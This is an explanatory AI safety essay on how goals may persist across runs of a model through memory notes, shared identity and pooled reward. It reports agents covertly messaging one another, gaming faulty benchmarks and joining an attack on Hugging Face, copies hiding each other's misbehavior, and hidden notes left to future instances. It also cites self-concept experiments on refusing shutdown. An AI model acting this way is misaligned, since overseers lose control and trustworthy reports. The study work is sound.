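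The defender thinks long-term aims have an advantage here, because a model with a distant goal has reason to work out how memories spread, while a model that cares only about its current score has little. The critic answers that working out how notes get selected is no harder than working out what earns reward in training, and that a model with short-term motives could do either.

They also disagree about how much the setting matters. In most training environments, the work disappears when the episode ends. In use, a model's work remains, and later runs continue it. The defender imagines a model that is asked to improve methods for supervising AI and notices a way to score highly without doing the work. If it works honestly, selection may replace it with a version that takes the shortcut. A model that cares about the project then has a reason to protect its aims from selection. The critic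 at first sees no difference between the settings, arguing that what matters is the period over which results count. Later the critic grants that thinking about long-term consequences is more natural for a model in use, but still expects few notes to turn that thinking into scheming.

The critic's reason is that the weights are fixed. The critic doubts that even a deliberate search would find text that makes a current Claude or GPT model scheme, and ordinary selection among notes is much less thorough. So if training didn't make a model power-seeking, its notes probably won't either. The critic expects faults that developers have already seen in training, such as careless work and reward hacking, to spread first. The defender accepts that a well-trained model lowers the risk, but doesn't think the risk becomes smaller than that of scheming that comes directly from training. Both would worry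 more about memories that aren't text.

A third participant points out that many separate memories may be developing at the same time. Even if most stay harmless, having more of them makes it more likely that at least one goes wrong, and it could then influence the others. Population size had a similar effect in Krueger and colleagues' game, where large populations were more likely to contain the unusual agents that selection went on to copy. The same effect would apply here only if the memories can affect one another.

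The critic has the better case about which notes survive in an ordinary retry loop. Such a loop reviews its notes after every attempt or every few, and in Reflexion's original design old notes drop out after at most three or so. A note whose benefit shows only after a dozen attempts wouldn't last that long. The defender's case is stronger for memories that last for months without regular scoring, where a note can survive because nobody deletes it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* predicts that models' motives will change during use as their memory and communication improve, much as culture has shaped human motives that evolution alone doesn't explain. A reply under *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that once selection continues during use, one has to specify which point in that use a prediction is about.

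Researchers could test this with harmless aims. They could fill a store with some notes that favor quick results and others that favor later ones, let the loop choose among them, and vary only how many attempts pass between reviews. If the notes favoring later results survived frequent reviews because the model kept rewriting them into new reflections, that would support the defender. If they survived only when reviews were rare, their success at the task would more likely be the reason.

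Several countermeasures listed by Redwood Research shorten the time a note has to produce a benefit or limit how many runs can read it. Developers could keep several independent memories, run some copies of the model without memory, or clear the memory periodically. Clearing it every ten attempts would remove the advantage of the patient note in the example, which needs twelve to break even, but it would also delete any legitimate information that takes that long to collect. A less disruptive option is a monitor that uses the same model without access to the shared memory. The notes can't influence this monitor, but it may miss problems that only someone who had read them would recognize.

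## Acting for other runs of the same model

The reflection writer in the room-booking example wrote "I booked Birch", but the actor that then read this sentence hadn't booked anything yet. If that actor takes the sentence literally, it will regard the failed attempt as its own, and the next attempt too. It could then work for later attempts for the same reason it works for this one. It wouldn't need a separate goal about the future, because the model's idea of itself would already cover more than one run.

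### Reward for one run or for all of them

Researchers have developed this idea mainly for models that seek reward for its own sake. An *on-episode reward seeker* seeks a high reward only for the current episode, while a *beyond-episode reward seeker* seeks it for everything it counts as itself, such as every run of the same weights. The two behave alike unless a run can help another run by giving up some of its own reward, or can gain reward in a way that reduces another run's.

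Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current one, so an episode can be shorter or longer than a transcript. If developers reward a model separately for doing a piece of work and for checking it, the two stages are different episodes. If they pool the results of several transcripts into one reward, those transcripts form a single episode. In LaMer, actions in the first attempt get credit for later attempts, so even an on-episode reward seeker would care about those attempts. In a loop like Reflexion's, no reward follows. Redwood Research is unsure what a reward seeker would do then, but thinks it could well act as if it were still in training.

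The distinction matters when one copy of a model checks another's work. An on-episode reward seeker that earns reward for accurate reports would report the other copy's misbehavior, because it gains nothing by covering it up. A beyond-episode reward seeker might keep quiet to protect the other copy's reward. Selfish runs could still cooperate. Redwood Research describes how one ambitious run could win over the others by promising them reward later.

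### What a model takes itself to be

A model could start reinforcement learning with an idea of itself that includes its other copies. The text it learned from usually describes an AI system as one individual with one name, however many copies are running. Developers often also train a consistent character that every copy shares. If most of the reinforcement learning comes after this character training, a model that begins to want reward may want it for every copy with its name.

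There is little direct evidence that models act for other runs of themselves. In one transcript, a model that researchers had trained to exploit flawed scores was asked to write a detector for such behavior. It reasoned about how to weaken the detector, although nobody was going to apply the detector to that episode. But this model is a poor guide to what ordinary training produces, because the researchers had built it to misbehave.

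In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested how a model's choices depend on its idea of itself. They point out that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published guidelines settle what a model's "I" refers to. They fine-tuned five open models on five answers: the model's weights, its current running process, its model family, its goal and its preferences. The training data for each answer was 1,200 short dialogues that contained statements about identity but no wishes or plans.

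Hao and Ho then asked the models whether an identical copy running elsewhere was them, and also proposed shutting down the current deployment, deleting its weights and handing its work to a substitute. The table gives percentages averaged over the five models.

| What the model learned to count as itself | Says the identical copy is itself | Accepts an identical copy as substitute | Accepts an unrelated model as substitute |
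|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no added training) | under 1 | 47 | 58 |
| Its weights | 70 | 74 | 18 |
| Its model family | 39 | 74 | 28 |
| Its goal | 80 | 95 | 52 |

Models that learned to identify with their preferences gave answers similar to those in the last row. Models that learned to identify with their running process never said the copy was them. In another scenario, where no copy of the weights would remain, the models that identified with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to refuse. So changing what a model identified with changed which endings it treated as a loss.

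The models in the first row almost never recognized an identical copy as themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that ordinary training already ties a model's idea of itself to its weights. They did slightly favor their own deployment, approving a proposal to copy it 15% of the time and never approving a proposal to copy an unrelated one. The other rows suggest that a model's idea of itself is easy to change, since short dialogues that didn't mention goals were enough to change it.

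The models made these choices in hypothetical scenarios and lost nothing by their answers. The copy also had the same context as the original, whereas a later attempt in a retry loop has the same weights but starts from different text. Under the definitions Hao and Ho used, a model that identifies with its weights would count the next attempt as itself, but one that identifies with its running process would not.

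### How training treats help for other runs

Suppose a run can give up an amount *c* of its own reward to raise another run's reward by *b*. If each run has its own reward, helping changes the helper's reward by −*c*, so training discourages it. If *K* runs all receive their average reward, helping changes that reward by

$$\frac{b - c}{K}$$

and training encourages it whenever *b* is larger than *c*. If the runs never affect one another, training leaves a wish to help other runs as it was.

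A beyond-episode reward seeker does badly when episodes interact and have separate rewards. Some training methods ask a model in a separate episode to confess how it did an earlier task. A model that wants reward for all its runs has a reason to hide a trick that worked, so that developers don't remove the trick. If it does hide the trick, it loses the reward for an honest confession. When several copies work on the same code and each earns reward for its own part, a copy that stops to help another falls behind on its own part. Leaving hints for future episodes also wastes actions, and a monitor may penalize it.

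A model that understood all this could act like an on-episode reward seeker during training so that the updates wouldn't remove its wider aim, much as Carlsmith's coin collector might turn down a trade. But the two motives differ only in how many runs the model counts as its own, so a small update could turn one into the other before the model learned to hide anything. Training would also offer many chances to help other runs, and each time the model took one, the update would push against the motive. A model that wanted paperclips would have less trouble keeping its goal, because it would rarely see a chance to make any.

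A reward seeker already tracks how its grading works, which is much of the information it needs to hide an aim. A model that hides its aim is more likely to pass its developers' inspections. After release, the aim could spread through stored notes.

Among near-future models that seek reward, one published estimate gives a 55% chance to on-episode reward seekers, 25% to beyond-episode reward seekers that hide their aim in training, and 20% to beyond-episode reward seekers that don't. The estimate assumes that models will be poor at hiding their aims, that their ideas of themselves will be easy to change, and that training episodes will interact to some extent. The last assumption favors on-episode reward seekers only if the interacting runs have separate rewards. If developers pool the rewards, the runs become one episode by Redwood Research's definition, and every kind of reward seeker learns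 to help the other runs.

### Notes from itself and to itself

Most runs of a model have no contact with earlier or later runs, but in a retry loop the model reads notes from earlier attempts. These notes are often in the first person, which encourages the model to treat them as its own, though it could still read them as someone else's. Experimenters could easily change "I booked Birch" to "the previous agent booked Birch" without losing any information.

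The sacrifice test could show whether identity matters if the experimenters also varied who makes the next attempt.

| What the actor cares about | The same model tries next | A different model tries next | Nobody tries next |
|---|---|---|---|
| This attempt | plays safe | plays safe | plays safe |
| Every run it counts as itself | probes | plays safe | plays safe |
| The room getting booked | probes | probes | plays safe |

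The different model would have to be equally good at using what the actor learned, and the actor would have to know that. Otherwise, the actor might prefer a successor of the same model for practical reasons. If first-person notes increased probing only when the same model came next, shared identity would be the most likely explanation.

A model might also be less critical of notes that seem to be its own. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic describes fictional scenarios in which the model reads that it has already begun to operate outside the company's control. The model generally continued the attempt, although it rarely started one itself. Anthropic's explanation is that the model deferred too much to the user, who in these scenarios was a past instance of the model. The prompt also told the model to continue, so the scenarios can't show whether it was being loyal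 to an earlier self or just following instructions.

The same system card reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found cases where an early version of Claude Opus 4 left hidden notes to future instances of itself to undermine its developers' intentions. According to Apollo, the attempts probably wouldn't have worked in practice. Most of the tests used prompts that told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and Anthropic thinks the results came largely, though not entirely, from this version's readiness to follow harmful instructions. Anthropic had no results from these tests for the released model. The notes show a run acting for the sake of later runs, but the goal they served may have come from the prompt.

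### Agents that gave up their own runs

A much larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some discovered they could leave messages for each other. Within five days, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

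These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with one from Redwood Research. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' private reasoning. About 95% of the agents were runs of an unreleased research model, and the rest were runs of GPT-5.6 Sol.

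METR found that agents usually shared what they had learned with no clear benefit to their own task, and rarely asked for anything in return. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. A method that worked on one task would probably work on others, so an agent that contributed to the search could hope to benefit from it. But METR saw no agents leaving the common work to others and then using the results, which is what a purely selfish run should have done.

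Some agents went further and risked their own runs. In one group of experiments, other agents could learn the result only after the agent running the experiment had submitted its work and stopped. One of these agents reasoned, in METR's paraphrase, that it wouldn't see the result and that helping would be altruistic. In other experiments, an agent disabled part of its own task with no way to restore it. One agent agreed to try something that might crash it permanently and promised to report back. Its transcript ends right after the experiment, and within minutes other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it.

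If the model accepts failure in one run so that other runs can succeed, it makes the same kind of trade as in the sacrifice test, except that the runs that benefit are already under way.

### Explanations that need no lasting goal

The agents that volunteered often believed they had little to lose. Many thought something earlier in their run had already disqualified them. According to METR, they were mistaken about the scoring, so some may have given up a run that could still have passed, but their motives depended on what they believed.

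Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of passing, which the experiment would destroy. The result would raise the chance of each of *N* other agents by *d*. If the agent gives another agent's success a weight of *w* relative to its own, the sacrifice pays when

$$w N d > p$$

If volunteering raises the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 300 other agents, they gain three expected successes in total. An agent with a 60% chance of passing should then volunteer only if *w* is above 0.2. One that estimates its own chance at 1% should volunteer if *w* is above about 0.003. For the second agent, almost any concern for the others is enough, and so is a slight tendency to do what they ask.

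The individual cases fit this calculation. One agent hesitated because it had a very large budget left, then agreed after others urged it to go ahead. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR doesn't know how that experiment turned out. Another agent, which had proposed one of the risky experiments, canceled its own version minutes before submitting its work because it judged that the result would add too little to justify the risk to its own task.

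The volunteers weren't a random sample, either. An agent that coordinated much of the work appointed recruiters, who looked for agents near the end of their budgets and persuaded them to take part. These agents had little chance of completing their tasks, so their willingness is poor evidence of what an agent with a good chance of finishing would do.

Some agents also came under pressure. One promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent replied that its score was already worthless and that the result would "save hundreds", and asked it to keep its promise. The reluctant agent wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." It seems to have decided to go ahead, but METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

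The agents may have treated such requests as instructions. A researcher told METR that they had learned in training to collaborate with others in certain cases. An agent that reads thousands of messages from cooperating agents may also simply continue the pattern, as some models did with inherited transcripts in the *Inherited Goal Drift* experiments.

METR had an AI model sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

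| Stated motive | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective or returning a favor | 21 |

The researchers did not check these labels in detail, and they cover the decision to join the attack, not the decision to sacrifice a run. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, for most of its analysis. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, so the anecdotes it selected may make the agents look more generous than they were.

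The agents' words also give little sign that they saw one another as themselves. They wrote of peers, a team and a collective, which all imply separate agents. They used "exact duplicate" for another agent with the same task, so the phrase wasn't a claim about identity. Runs of both models had access to anything the agents posted, so even if each agent counted every run with its own weights as itself, that wouldn't explain all of the help. The incident is better evidence that runs will give something up for other runs than that they see those runs as themselves.

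### Parallel runs and later attempts

One exchange came close to a retry loop. The agent that started the main message board had concluded that its task was impossible when a new agent appeared with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent it full notes so that it could take over the research. In its reasoning, the second agent called the first its predecessor, and it went on to direct hundreds of agents. A reflection writer does much the same for the next attempt, but the first agent gave up little by writing its notes and was still running a good while later.

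Otherwise, the agents were running in parallel, mostly on different tasks. The agents they helped stood to benefit within hours or days, so an agent could care about many other runs without caring about anything after that week. Concern for other runs is a cross-attempt goal only when those runs come later, and the incident provides little evidence about whether the agents cared about later runs.

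The scope that METR had agreed with OpenAI did not include how the behavior arose in training. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unapproved message boards during training in May 2026, so at least some training episodes were interacting. METR notes that other companies' agents have improvised boards too. If each run had its own reward, reading a useful message would have raised a run's reward, but posting one would not. However, many training methods reinforce everything in a successful transcript, so if a run both read and posted messages, the posting could have been reinforced along with the reading. A similar correlation kept some of Krueger and colleagues' agents cooperating.

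If OpenAI pooled rewards across runs when it trained the agents to collaborate, that would have encouraged posting more directly. Either route could produce agents that help other runs out of habit, without wanting those runs to succeed. Researchers could test for this habit by giving an agent a message board that it knows nobody else will read. If the agent posts there as often as it does on a shared one, it isn't posting for the sake of other runs.
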